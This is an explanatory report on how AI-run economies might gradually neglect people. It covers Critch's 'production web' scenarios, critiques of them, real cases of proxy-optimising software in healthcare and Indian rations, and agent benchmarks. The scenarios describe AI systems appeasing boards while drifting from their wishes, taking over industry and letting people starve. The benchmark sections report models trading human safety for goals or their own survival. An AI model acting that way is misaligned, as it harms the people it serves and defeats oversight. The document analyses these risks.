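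Overseeing a machine is harder when it is better at the job than the overseer. If a hospital uses AI because it finds cancers that doctors miss, a doctor who disagrees with it will often be wrong. Bainbridge called checking such a system "an impossible task". A person can still catch obvious failures, such as a scan filed under the wrong patient's name, and can stop a system that is behaving oddly. But an overseer who lacks practice or time can't be expected to catch subtle errors.

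Regular practice without AI would help, but doctors would find fewer growths while practising. In the Norwegian trial, less experienced doctors found growths in 39.5% of patients with AI and 31.9% before they had it. If they switched it off for one patient in ten, they would miss growths that AI would have helped them find in about eight of every 1,000 patients. More growths could be missed if AI also helps experts, as it did in an American study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies described in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026). Practising on a simulator would avoid these missed growths, but its designers could only include faults they had thought of.

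### Which losses can people reverse?

How quickly people could recover depends mainly on what they would have to rebuild. The times below are rough judgements.

| What has gone | How to restore it | Likely time |
|---|---|---|
| Familiarity with paper records | Printed forms and practice | Days to weeks |
| A doctor's habit of looking carefully without AI | Regular work without AI | Weeks to months |
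| A food reserve | Surplus harvests or imports | Months to years |
| Farming with animals | Breeding, training and teaching | Several years |
| A medical specialty that nobody has practised | Training new specialists | A decade or more |

Training an American radiologist takes about nine years from the start of medical school, even with experienced radiologists to teach. A hospital that stopped training people to read scans could start again fairly easily while its older doctors were still working. Thirty years later, new trainees would have textbooks and old scans, but no colleague who had ever read a scan without AI.

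## How could systems that maximise production come to neglect people?

Practice and spare supplies help people when machines stop. They would help much less if the machines kept running but made less and less of what people need. Nobody has seen this happen to a whole economy, so people who worry about it have mostly written scenarios, which can show how one event might lead to another but not how likely any of it is.

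### The production web

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, described a "production web" in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). His story begins with software that reads a company's accounts and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers soon let it direct their staff and settle disputes. Companies that use it make deals faster, so the others have to adopt it or fall behind.

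Mostly automated companies then begin to trade with one another. Critch lists five industries: materials, real estate, construction, utilities and "precision manufacturing", whose robots can build almost anything if they have materials, a site, some 3D printers and electricity. Together these companies need nothing from the rest of the economy. If a mine's digger wears out, the manufacturer can build another with metal from the mine and power from the utility. Farms and hospitals aren't on the list because machines don't need food or medical care.

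Within a few years, software and robots replace nearly all of these companies' workers, who leave with generous retirement packages. Goods are plentiful and cheap, so nobody can make a legal case that the companies are harming consumers. The companies also stop using banks, which are too slow for them, so regulators lose the payment records that would show what the companies are doing. Even board members can't tell whether the companies are serving people or just keeping them content.

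The software has learned to pursue something close to maximum production, because that worked well for companies when developers trained it. People eventually realise that this goal doesn't include their survival. By then they rely on the companies for basic needs, and the factories are well defended. The companies no longer have a reason to keep people content, and they gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and the machines don't.

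Critch retells the story with different details. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, governments demand detailed reports from the companies, but some countries grow rich by relaxing their rules to attract the companies, and stricter countries have to follow or fall behind. Some people ask their governments to shut the companies down, but this would mean a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

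Critch compares the process to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. The group keeps going no matter who is in front, and anyone who wanders off catches up. Similarly, closing one company would leave its competitors under the same pressure to automate. He therefore thinks people need ways to reduce competition between companies as well as ways to correct individual AI systems.

Critch wrote every version himself, so their shared ending isn't evidence that a real economy would end the same way. The fastest version depends on factories that each build five more factories a day. If none shut down, one factory would become about 280,000 in a week, and Critch gives no engineering calculation to support this growth rate.

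In the same version, before the factories spread, automated organisations build 100,000 free homes a day and run farms that feed people for free, partly to discourage opposition. If events went this way, living standards would rise before they collapsed, so plentiful food and housing wouldn't prove that people were safe.

### An economy for people and an economy for machines

In 2024 Critch named this process "industrial dehumanization" and divided industries into two groups.

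| | What it does | Industries |
|---|---|---|
| Human economy | Serves people but not machines | Healthcare, agriculture, education, entertainment, environmental stewardship |
| Machine economy | Creates and maintains machines | Mining, materials, real estate, construction, utilities, manufacturing, freight |

The machine economy also serves people. Builders put up both houses and factories, and utilities supply both homes and data centres. Machines would still need these industries if there were no people, but they would not need maternity wards.

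A farm needs tractors, diesel and fertiliser from the machine economy, while a tractor factory needs farms mainly because its workers eat. If robots replaced those workers, the factory could carry on without farms, but farms still couldn't last long without the factory. Critch expects the human economy to shrink as the machine economy grows, until people can no longer survive.

In Critch's 2021 stories, production systems can come to neglect people without anyone wanting them to. By 2024 he was also emphasising people who accept that machines will replace humanity, an attitude he calls "successionism". He uses it to explain why the process would continue even if engineers learned to make AI obedient. Most people would presumably tell an obedient AI to keep growing food, but Critch argues that some powerful people wouldn't.

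Critch describes several ways people could come to think like this. Some care only about their own goals or group, or think only about a short-term aim. Others think humanity deserves to die for the harm it has done, or would sacrifice humanity for a technologically transformed future. Some might love an AI partner more than other people, or regard AI systems as humanity's children. Critch expects 1% to 10% of people to tolerate the process and gain power from it, until AI replaces them too.

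He also thinks that more than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10%, already feel this way. He bases this on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, which is more evidence than most people have, but they weren't a random sample. Some may have said it to shock him, knowing that he worries about extinction. Others may believe that humanity should be replaced but be unwilling to help replace it.

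His category is also very broad. One of his examples of short-sightedness is an oil executive who does nothing about global warming. The executive may not have accepted anyone's extinction, but may simply avoid thinking about the consequences. Better evidence of the danger might change the executive's mind, but not that of someone who wanted humanity to end.

### Critch's estimates

In the same 2024 account, Critch put the chance of human extinction at about 85%. Of this, 35 percentage points came from people losing control of one of the first systems with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. The other 50 came from industrial dehumanization after people had survived that first danger. He thought industrial dehumanization would most likely become unstoppable between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying between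 2040 and 2050.

The 50% is a more pessimistic figure than it looks. Out of 100 possible futures, people would keep control of the first AGI systems in 65, and industrial dehumanization would then kill everyone in 50 of those:

50 ÷ 65 ≈ 77%

So Critch thinks that solving the better-known problem of controlling AI would still leave people with less than a one-in-four chance of survival.

These numbers are his personal judgements, and he hasn't published a model that others could use to check them. He says his forecast of when AGI will arrive comes from years of research and forecasting practice that he couldn't sum up in a blog post. His estimates have also risen a great deal since 2021, though the categories aren't quite the same. That year he gave at least a 10% chance to several cultures gradually giving up control of their technology until everyone died, and at most about a 3% chance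 to a single AI power taking over the world.

Critch doesn't regard extinction as unavoidable. He presents the 85% as a forecast that he would like his readers to change if they can.

### Three routes to hunger in a rich economy

Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar decline that could happen without anyone accepting human extinction. In the milder version, people stay well off through investments or public payments, but AI systems make a growing share of economic decisions and most new production serves AI.

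In the worse version, people can't meet their basic needs even though the economy as a whole is rich. Kulveit and colleagues suggest three ways this could happen.

One way is through **competition for resources**. If a data centre can earn more from a unit of electricity than a bakery can, it can outbid the bakery, which then has to charge more for bread or close. The same could happen with land and raw materials, so food and heating could become unaffordable while total production kept rising. How far this went would depend on how scarce land and energy remained and how much money people had.

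The second is **neglect of supply chains**. A refrigerated lorry might cost £1,000 a day to run whether it carries food for 1,000 customers or 50. If the number of customers falls from 1,000 to 50, each one's share of that cost rises from £1 to £20, and the company will probably cancel the route before all of them stop buying. Kulveit and colleagues expect the prices of goods that take a lot of physical resources to rise first, and some necessities to become effectively unavailable later. Entertainment could still be cheap, because AI would make thinking cheap, so some people might have virtual worlds to enjoy but be unable to get fresh milk.

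The third is **loss of economic decision-making**. Financial markets might move too fast for people to take part, and the economy might become too complicated for them to regulate. Kulveit and colleagues compare people in this position to cattle on an industrial farm, which depend on systems they neither understand nor influence. Farmers feed their cattle, so losing control wouldn't by itself make anyone hungry. But if insulin ran short and no official could work out why, the shortage would be hard to fix.

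Kulveit and colleagues also explain why companies might replace people even before AI is clearly better. An employer has to pay a worker's social security contributions and meet safety rules, but has few such duties towards software. Companies may also stop training people for jobs they expect AI to take. If the AI then turns out worse than expected, they may have to use it anyway.

### Solar panels on the farmland

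*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) includes a story about competition for land. It is one of several stories about omnicide, the killing of all or almost all people, that Critch and Tsimerman wrote for readers who ask how AI could possibly cause extinction. They present the stories as possibilities that people can avoid.

In this scenario, humanoid robots become common from 2027. They are patient and good at keeping secrets, and many people come to think of them as friends. Some robots argue that they are conscious, often because somebody trained or asked them to. More and more countries give certain robots the same legal rights as people, and some ban owning intelligent robots because they consider it a form of slavery. AI systems first advise politicians and later win elections themselves.

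In 2030 robots join the workforce as legal persons. They promise to give their earnings to charity and pay small dividends to their creators. They soon do almost all valuable work and become the main customers for goods and the majority of voters. In one region after another, covering fields with solar panels becomes more profitable than growing crops. People protest, but they have little money or political power, and robots kill those who turn violent. Within a few years of farming's collapse, most of the remaining people starve or die of other side effects such as pollution.

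The scenario needs at least five things to be true:

1. Robots become cheaper and better than people at nearly all work, including physical work, within a few years.
2. Governments let robots earn and spend their own money.
3. Robots can vote, and there are enough of them to outvote people.
4. Robots and their politicians don't use their money or power to protect food supplies.
5. Resistance fails everywhere, so that no country keeps enough farmland to feed its people.

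If each of these assumptions had a 50% chance of coming true once the earlier ones had, the whole story would have about a 3% chance of happening. The 50% figure is only illustrative, and some of the assumptions look much less likely. For example, governments have strong reasons not to give the vote to something a factory can produce by the million. The fourth assumption is also odd. The robots have promised their earnings to charity, but Critch and Tsimerman don't explain why none of that money buys food for starving people.

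A detailed story can be unlikely even if the general danger is real. People could lose their farmland without robots ever getting the vote, for example if a few human owners controlled the robots and wanted the land for something else. But that is a different argument, and anyone making it would have to explain why those owners had so much power and cared so little about everyone else.

### Would something worse happen first?

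AI that could run every mine, power station and factory could probably also make terrible weapons. One reader of Critch's 2024 account therefore doubted that people would survive long enough for industry to crowd them out. The reader thought that if AI was going to kill everyone, it would probably do so much faster, by accident or because somebody used it to.

Critch replied that his 35% already included many of these cases. If people lost control of AI and it then built an economy that killed them, he would count that as loss of control. He agrees that extinction within ten years would probably happen that way. His other 50% covers slower futures, including deaths from armed conflict, pollution and the loss of resources.

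This explains his calculation but doesn't fully answer the objection. People would have to avoid destroying themselves with extremely dangerous technology for ten or twenty years, and then fail to stop their farms from closing. A society capable of avoiding that destruction might well be able to keep its farms open too. But preventing one sudden attack is a different kind of problem from restraining thousands of ordinary businesses, and people could be good at one and bad at the other.

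### Would obedient machines let their owners starve?

Paul Christiano, who researches how to make AI do what its users want, raised a harder problem for the production web. He argued that an AI that really served a company's shareholders could compete as fiercely as any other company and then spend some of the proceeds on food, water and air for them. He couldn't see at what point an obedient AI would stop doing this.

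Critch answered that the boards would give up control a little at a time. At first the AI running a company checks its decisions with the board. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to check less often. The AI may warn that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, but the board goes ahead because its competitors are doing the same. Every board would prefer all of them to slow down, but they fail to reach an agreement. Competition law could make this harder because it restricts agreements between rival companies.

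Christiano wasn't persuaded. He thought an AI that keeps the board happy while drifting away from what its members really want is plainly misaligned. On that view, the production web is an example of the familiar problem of AI that doesn't do what people want, and better alignment would prevent it.

The disagreement is partly about how hard it would be to check such a system. If a small team could do it in two days, boards would be skipping a quick precaution because of competition, and an agreement between companies would help. If it took thousands of people several years, hardly any company could afford to do it properly, and researchers would need to build AI that people could trust after much less checking.

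They also disagree about what it would cost a company to look after people. Suppose two companies can each grow by 10% a year if they reinvest everything, and one gives up a twentieth of that growth to keep people fed, so it grows by 9.5% a year. After 30 years, it would be 15 times its original size and about 87% as big as its rival. Even if the rival doubled every year and the company feeding people grew by 95%, that company would still be nearly half as big as its rival after 30 years. It could pay for the food out of profits without charging its customers more.

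Critch accepts that supporting people would cost very little in the long run, but he thinks companies that aim only to grow could still win early on, when everything was changing quickly. The example above suggests that growing slightly faster wouldn't be enough. They might, for instance, use force or take over resources that the other company couldn't do without.

Christiano's objection is most reassuring for people who own shares. An AI that perfectly served a company's shareholders could still leave everyone else without food, unless the shareholders or the government chose to pay for it.

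### Would powerful people allow it?

Most wealth and political power belong to people who would strongly oppose human extinction. Another of Critch's critics pointed out in 2021 that the United States, its NATO allies and Japan produced more than $40 trillion a year, and China more than $14 trillion, out of a world total of over $130 trillion. These governments regulate companies for much less serious reasons than extinction, and they have so far avoided nuclear war with one another. Honest AI advisers would warn these governments' leaders that they were about to die along with everyone else.

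Critch replied that he saw at least a 10% chance of two or more cultures racing to give up control of their technology until people died out. That risk would be alarming, but it is consistent with his critic usually being right. His later argument about successionists doesn't settle the matter either, because if 5% of people tolerate extinction, they would still have to overcome or mislead the other 95%, including most of those who run governments and armies.

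The comparison with nuclear war may also be too hopeful. A leader who starts a nuclear war could be dead within hours, which is a strong reason not to start one. Losing farmland to industry would be more like climate change. Each new factory would harm everyone slightly and benefit its owner greatly, and leaders might never reach a point where they had to stop to save their own lives.

A slow decline would at least give people time to respond. One of Critch's readers suggested using AI to work out where the economy was heading and which policies would help. If most powerful people already want all of humanity to survive, and not just themselves, agreeing on the facts could be a large part of the solution.

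### What the scenarios leave out about resistance

Jedlička argues that gradual scenarios include the feedback that makes matters worse but leave out the feedback that would counteract it. For example, if AI takes people's jobs, the companies that own it get richer and can lobby for weaker rules, which lets them replace more workers. But the people who lost their jobs may also organise, vote for restrictions or smash the machines.

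English textile workers known as Luddites broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s. Jedlička thinks workers threatened by AI may be better placed to organise than those earlier workers were, because many are highly skilled professionals. American film and television writers have already gone on strike for rules about AI. He expects a split between people whose livelihoods depend on AI companies and people who have lost out to them, and he expects some of the second group to form radical movements against AI.

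He also thinks countries would take different paths. The European Union has stronger protections for workers than the United States, and the Chinese government has tighter control over its companies. This matters because extinction would require the process to succeed everywhere. If one large region kept its farms and could defend them, people would survive there.

People might also act before AI could replace them. If enough depositors believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. Fear of losing control to powerful AI could likewise change the outcome, if it became widespread and led to laws or unrest that stopped anyone from building such systems. Jedlička calls this kind of upheaval a "social singularity", by analogy with the "technological singularity", a point at which AI progress transforms the world.

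This is a good reason to doubt any story in which people notice nothing until it is too late, but a weaker reason to expect a good outcome. The Luddites lost, and Jedlička accepts that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. He also says that a suppressed revolt can strengthen the existing order. He uses his historical examples to suggest possibilities, and doesn't offer a predictive model or claim to have ruled out disempowerment.

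He mainly criticises two gradual scenarios, one by Kulveit and colleagues and one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh. The criticism applies only partly to Critch, whose stories include some resistance. People in the production web story ask their governments to shut the companies down, and people in the farmland story protest. But each attempt fails within a few sentences, and whether it would fail is one of the main things a reader needs to know.

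### Protecting the industries that serve people

Critch proposes strengthening the human economy before the machine economy can do without it. A company that earns its money from living patients has a reason to want people alive, and can lobby for laws to keep them alive. He hopes people will act as a special interest group in relation to machines, much as an industry lobbies government for favourable rules. He also supports laws that require human involvement in industry, and social movements that help people enjoy life and value one another.

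He thinks healthcare is the most promising industry. It helps people now, whether or not his forecasts are right. It also gives researchers a practical test of whether AI can care for people while respecting their choices. He also expects it to cause less international tension than other uses of AI. Much better Chinese hospitals would probably alarm the United States less than much better Chinese entertainment, which could carry propaganda.

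Critch discloses a financial interest in this argument. He co-founded HealthcareAgents, a company that uses AI to collect patients' medical records, research their health questions and help them prepare for appointments. His co-founders include Jaan Tallinn, who shares his concerns about AI. Critch also volunteers for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gives grants to businesses as well as charities and has invited applications from companies that serve people. Readers have reason to be more careful about accepting his remedy because he also sells it. But that doesn't make him wrong, and he may have started the company because he believed the argument.

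The main objection is that people who had lost their economic, political and military power couldn't make anyone keep these protections. Critch agrees, and says that people must, almost by definition, keep some power over machines to avoid extinction. He says patients still have some because they are the final customers of healthcare. He wants to preserve that power while it exists, and gives this about a 15% chance of success.

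A healthcare company's influence comes largely from its income. If people lost their wages and the government stopped paying for their treatment, hospitals would lose money and their lobbyists would become less useful when people needed them most. A strong healthcare industry might slow the decline, but it couldn't by itself replace the income patients had lost.

But an industry doesn't have to be large to keep political support. American farms provide little more than 1% of the country's jobs, yet farmers have kept their subsidies for decades. If healthcare companies could get similar protection into law while they were still powerful, it might last for some time after their income fell, as long as the government was willing to enforce it.

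Another reader suggested reserving certain tasks for people with professional qualifications, as the law already does for many doctors and lawyers. This would keep people involved, though it would slow economic growth to some extent. But Utah has already waived such rules to let AI renew prescriptions, and it did so while doctors were still in short supply and could object.

Strengthening healthcare also wouldn't protect it from shortages elsewhere. Hospitals need electricity, steel, plastics and transport, all of which come from the machine economy. If automated companies bought up most of these, a hospital could run out of syringes even if it had loyal patients and effective lobbyists.

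## Do automated systems already put cost or output ahead of people?

Hospitals, insurers and governments already use software to help decide who gets care or food. Some of this software optimizes a proxy for the intended goal, and in a few cases researchers or courts have looked closely at who lost out.

### A risk score that predicted cost

Many American hospitals offer extra help to patients with complicated illnesses, such as a nurse who phones them regularly and appointments at short notice. Places are limited, so hospitals use software to find the patients who need one most. According to SCAN Health Plan's *dissecting algorithmic bias*, one such product reaches 70 million patients a year.

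*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined how this product scored 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large teaching hospital between 2013 and 2015. The software calculated each patient's risk score from the previous year's insurance claims, including diagnoses and prescriptions, but did not use race. The hospital automatically put patients with the top 3% of scores forward for the programme.

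The score actually predicted how much each patient's care would cost over the next year. Cost is a plausible stand-in for illness, because care for sicker people tends to cost more and insurers already record it. The predictions were also accurate. Care for Black and White patients with the same score went on to cost about the same.

But at the cut-off for the top 3%, Black patients were sicker, with an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions compared with 3.8 for White patients. Among patients with the same number of conditions, Black patients cost about $1,800 less per year than White patients, partly because they found it harder to get care.

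Suppose two women have the same four chronic illnesses. One lives near a clinic and sees her specialists regularly, and her care will cost $8,000 next year. The other can't get time off work for appointments, so her care will cost $4,000. The software predicts both figures exactly. If the programme takes everyone with a predicted cost above $6,000, only the first woman gets a nurse, although the second is just as ill and already receives less care.

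Both women would get in if the programme took everyone with at least three chronic conditions instead of selecting people by predicted cost. Better cost predictions wouldn't help the second woman, because the prediction of her costs is already perfect.

Without a nurse, she may also go on missing appointments, which would keep her costs low and exclude her again the next year. Her score might rise only after an expensive emergency that the programme could have prevented.

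Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that if Black and White patients at the cut-off for extra help were equally ill, Black patients' share of those chosen would rise from 17.7% to 46.5%. They simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the difference in illness disappeared.

Changing only what the software predicts had a smaller effect. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the researchers trained a model to predict total cost, and 26.7% when they trained one to predict the number of active chronic conditions. The second model still used insurance claims, which can miss undiagnosed illnesses in patients who rarely see a doctor.

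*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* notes that the main results come from one algorithm at one medical centre and may not apply elsewhere. But the manufacturer found the same problem in its own data on 3.7 million insured patients across the country. Working with the researchers, it tried a score that combined predicted cost with predicted health, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients by 84% without requiring a new kind of software.

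Hospitals may also be able to look for this fault without a huge study. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a tool called AEquity, which compares possible targets, such as total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions. Its developers report that it could identify the least biased target from a sample of 1,024 patients, about 3% of the available data. Someone still has to propose a better target and have the data to test it.

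Human review didn't solve the problem at the teaching hospital. Doctors could see the risk scores of patients who fell below the cut-off for automatic enrolment but were still at fairly high risk, and could choose to enrol them. They corrected only a small part of the bias, far less than changing what the software predicted would have. A doctor looking at one patient's low score can't easily tell that the software gives low scores to thousands of similar patients.

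### The lawsuit over nH Predict

Patients' families have accused UnitedHealth, the largest health insurer in the United States, of using software to cut short older patients' care after they leave hospital. UnitedHealth sells Medicare Advantage plans, in which the government pays private insurers to provide Medicare benefits. Its subsidiary naviHealth uses a program called nH Predict when it reviews patients' stays in skilled nursing facilities, which provide daily nursing or rehabilitation.

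*No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, sets out the families' case. The program compares a patient with records of about six million others and estimates how many days of care the patient should need. Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family then paid for his care for nearly a year, until he died.

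According to the newsletter, internal documents show that in 2023 naviHealth aimed to keep rehabilitation stays within 1% of the program's estimate, and that staff who missed this target risked discipline. For a 20-day estimate, 1% is less than five hours. If the target applied to the average across many patients, staff could allow one person an extra week only by shortening other people's stays.

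UnitedHealth Group disputes this account. Its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) calls nH Predict a "data-driven care support tool" that helps patients and staff plan. It says that naviHealth's roughly 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, may approve care but not deny it, and that they refer doubtful cases to one of about 122 doctors, who review each patient individually. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), the company admits that it didn't cover the care Lokken received after the denial, but denies most of the families' other allegations.

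Both accounts could be partly true. A doctor might sign every denial while relying heavily on the program's estimate, especially if the company judged staff by how closely they followed it. Another insurer, Cigna, faces a lawsuit alleging that its software let doctors deny claims in batches, at about one a second. If that is accurate, the doctors did hardly any medical review before denying those claims.

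No court has decided whether nH Predict denied anyone care. In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He allowed the families to argue that UnitedHealth broke its contractual promise that doctors and clinical staff would make the decisions. To win on that point, the families need to show that UnitedHealth used the program in place of those people, but not that the program's estimates were bad.

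The case has since been mainly about evidence. In the *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota told UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how nH Predict works, whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions, and how much the company expected to save by buying naviHealth. She also ordered it to produce records from its internal AI Review Board. UnitedHealth does not have to hand over the program's source code or underlying data.

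Elkins's order also cites an investigation by US Senate staff, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict, from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022. This fits the families' account, but naviHealth took over the reviews when nH Predict came into use, so the rise could reflect stricter reviewers, nH Predict or both. Insurers had also relaxed some of their checks early in the COVID-19 pandemic.

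In August 2026, UnitedHealth asked to add a defence called the filed rate doctrine (*Defendants' Motion to Amend*, 2026). The doctrine generally prevents courts from awarding damages that would in effect change a price approved by a regulator. Elkins agreed at a hearing on September 1 (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Scheduling Order*, 2026), and the company filed its new answer three days later. She also gave the families until October 14 to name their experts and told both sides to propose new dates for the remaining steps.

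In May, *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gave the families until the end of 2026 to ask the court to let them sue on behalf of all affected patients. Under that timetable, the case would be ready for trial in December 2027 at the earliest, and the September changes could push that date back.

### How many mistakes can appeals correct?

The 90% error rate that news reports often give for nH Predict comes from the families' complaint, which claims that about 90% of the denials patients appealed were reversed. The complaint also claims that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the other denials may have been wrong much less often.

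By the complaint's figures, patients appeal 20 of every 10,000 denials and win 18 of those appeals. Nobody knows how many of the other 9,980 denials were wrong.

| Share of unappealed denials that were wrong | Patients who wrongly went without cover |
|---|---|
| 90% | 8,982 |
| 50% | 4,990 |
| 10% | 998 |

Even on the most favourable of these assumptions, appeals would correct 18 mistakes and leave almost a thousand uncorrected. A high success rate helps the few patients who appeal, but it does little for those who are too ill to fill in the forms or who believe the insurer must be right.

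Figures for the whole Medicare Advantage industry are less extreme. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that insurers made nearly 50 million decisions about whether to approve care in advance in 2023 and refused 3.2 million requests. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of the refusals and won more than 80% of those appeals. That means insurers reversed around 300,000 refusals, and about 2.8 million went unchallenged.

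Federal investigators found that about 95% of appeals over skilled nursing stays succeeded, as did 97% of those involving requests naviHealth had processed. The small difference is weak evidence that nH Predict made naviHealth's decisions worse than other insurers'. The high success rate across the industry suggests that patients had a problem with insurers generally, whatever software the insurers used.

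The insurer's incentives help explain why. The government pays it a largely fixed amount for each member, so an extra week of nursing comes out of the insurer's own money. If it refuses a week that it should have covered and the patient appeals, it usually pays what it would have paid anyway, plus the cost of handling the appeal. If the patient doesn't appeal, it keeps the money. A manager who looked only at spending would count those unchallenged refusals as savings.

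### Fingerprints for food rations in India

An experiment in India provides much better evidence about what happens when a government automates access to food. India's Public Distribution System sells heavily subsidised grain to hundreds of millions of people through local ration shops. Some shopkeepers recorded sales that never happened and sold the grain elsewhere for a profit. To stop this, states began requiring customers to prove their identity with a fingerprint, which a machine in the shop checks against Aadhaar, the national identity database.

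In *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (2025), Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar studied these checks in Jharkhand, one of India's poorest states. The government randomly chose 87 of 132 areas to get the machines first, while the other 45 waited. About 15 million people across the 132 areas were entitled to rations. Because the order was random, later differences between the two groups were probably due to the machines.

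The fingerprint checks alone didn't reduce theft. A shopkeeper could still take a real customer's fingerprint and hand over less grain than the machine recorded. The average household had slightly more trouble collecting rations. Households that hadn't linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card before the change received about 10% less.

Theft did fall sharply after the state began using the machines' records to decide how much grain to send each shop. The state didn't randomise this second change, so the researchers compared results before and after it. Much of the saving came from grain that shopkeepers could no longer steal, but households also received less.

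An example with invented numbers shows how an honest household could lose its food this way. A shop receives 1,000 kilograms of grain a month, and its machine records sales of 800. After five months, officials calculate that the shop has 1,000 kilograms left, so they send nothing in the sixth month. But the shopkeeper has already sold that grain without recording it. Customers that month find no grain, even though their fingerprints work and the officials' arithmetic is correct.

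Across the reforms, between 1.5 million and 2 million people entitled to rations lost access to them at some point. Some may have missed only a month, but that is a long time for a family that relies on cheap rice. The reforms also saved money, and a government that stops theft can feed more people with the same budget. The experiment shows that spending on grain can fall both because less is stolen and because hungry people get less food, and the total alone doesn't show how much of the drop came from each.

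Muralidharan and colleagues attribute the harm mainly to how the state managed the change, not to biometric identification itself. For example, the state could have started its calculations afresh when the new system began, instead of assuming that shops still held grain from earlier months.

Their earlier large experiment in Andhra Pradesh, another Indian state, supports this. It tested biometric cards for paying pensions and wages from a public employment scheme. Payments became faster and less money went missing, with no sign that people lost access. When necessary, officials let people receive payments without a successful biometric check. A later review by Muralidharan and colleagues lists building in safeguards as the first of its five recommendations.

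A more recent Indian programme uses face recognition to check identity before giving food to pregnant women, new mothers and young children. Tyagi, writing for the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian research institute, reports that failed checks have delayed or interrupted this food in several states. In some cases the system didn't match a mother's face to an old photograph, and her child lost benefits, even though the check wasn't on the child, who was too young to appeal. These are reports of individual failures, so they don't show how common the problem is.

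### Was AI responsible?

The hospital risk score used machine learning in a broad sense, because its makers fitted it to past data to predict future costs. nH Predict also draws on past patients' records, and the plaintiffs suing over it call it artificial intelligence, but the public documents don't establish which methods it uses. In Jharkhand, software matched fingerprints, but the harm came mostly from ordinary rules about identity documents and deliveries. None of these systems was a language model or an agent that could make its own plans.

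People also chose what each system was for. Developers chose to predict cost, naviHealth's managers allegedly set the 1% target, and state officials decided how to calculate deliveries. Much more intelligent software with the same targets might not have helped the women in the example, the nursing home patients or the ration holders.

In these cases, badly chosen targets harmed people whom institutions still depended on. The hospital needed its patients' business, an insurer with no members would receive no money from the government, and Jharkhand's poorest households supply workers and voters. The cases should therefore not be treated as early signs of machines neglecting people they don't need.

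An institution can need a group of people and still treat individual members badly, as with fruit pickers. These cases can't show whether institutions would treat people even worse if they stopped needing them, because in every case the institution still needed them.

### Testing AI agents with difficult choices

Before anyone puts a language model in charge of a farm or hospital, researchers can test whether it would sacrifice people's welfare to reach a goal. In these tests, the model usually acts as an agent, meaning it chooses actions as well as answering questions, and the people it could harm are fictional.

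*ManagerBench* (2025) puts a model in the position of a manager. In each scenario, the model must choose between an option that meets a business goal but harms people and one that protects people but does worse on the goal. It can't propose a compromise. For instance, an agent running a farm might have to choose between a larger harvest with more injuries among pickers and a smaller harvest with fewer injuries.

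A model could do well on these questions just by avoiding anything that sounds bad. *ManagerBench* therefore includes a control set in which the only damage is to objects. In that set, a sensible manager should usually pursue the goal, because keeping a business going matters more than a few scratched desks. A model that protects the desks as carefully as the workers may be avoiding all harm by habit, without weighing how serious it is.

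Suppose model A protects people in 95% of cases but also protects objects in 90%, while model B protects people in 85% of cases and objects in 10%. Model A harms fewer people, but a company would find it almost useless and might replace it or tell it to be less cautious. Model B is much better at distinguishing people from objects, but it harms people in 15% of cases, which would be appalling in a real workplace.

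Many of the models in the study repeatedly chose harmful options to reach their goals. Others avoided harming people but were also reluctant to damage objects. When asked separately how harmful an option was, the models gave ratings similar to people's. This suggests that they generally recognised the harm but gave it too little weight when a goal was at stake, so teaching them to recognise harm better would probably not be enough.

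Herrador's *PacifAIst* (2025) uses 700 scenarios to test whether AI systems put human safety ahead of their own survival, their resources or their ability to finish a task. Among eight leading models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash put people first most often, scoring about 90%, and OpenAI's GPT-5 did so least often, scoring about 79%. Some models did noticeably worse when their own survival was at stake. All the models came out in 2025 or earlier, so the ranking doesn't describe the systems companies sell now.

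A model can score low on such tests without choosing to hurt anyone. *ConflictBench* (2026) also uses questions from *PacifAIst*, and under its grading instructions for open-ended answers, evasive answers and refusals score zero, as do answers that put the AI first. An agent that won't answer could still be dangerous in an emergency, but that is a different problem from deliberately letting someone die.

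*ConflictBench* tests agents over several steps, with pictures as well as text. In one part, an agent that has agreed to sacrifice itself to protect a city receives increasingly insistent messages to change its mind, on the grounds that the people are ungrateful and the sacrifice is a mistake. After each message, the agent has to decide whether to continue. This is useful because a single question shows only an agent's first decision. An AI system that runs a hospital's budget might protect patients at first but give way after months of pressure to spend less.

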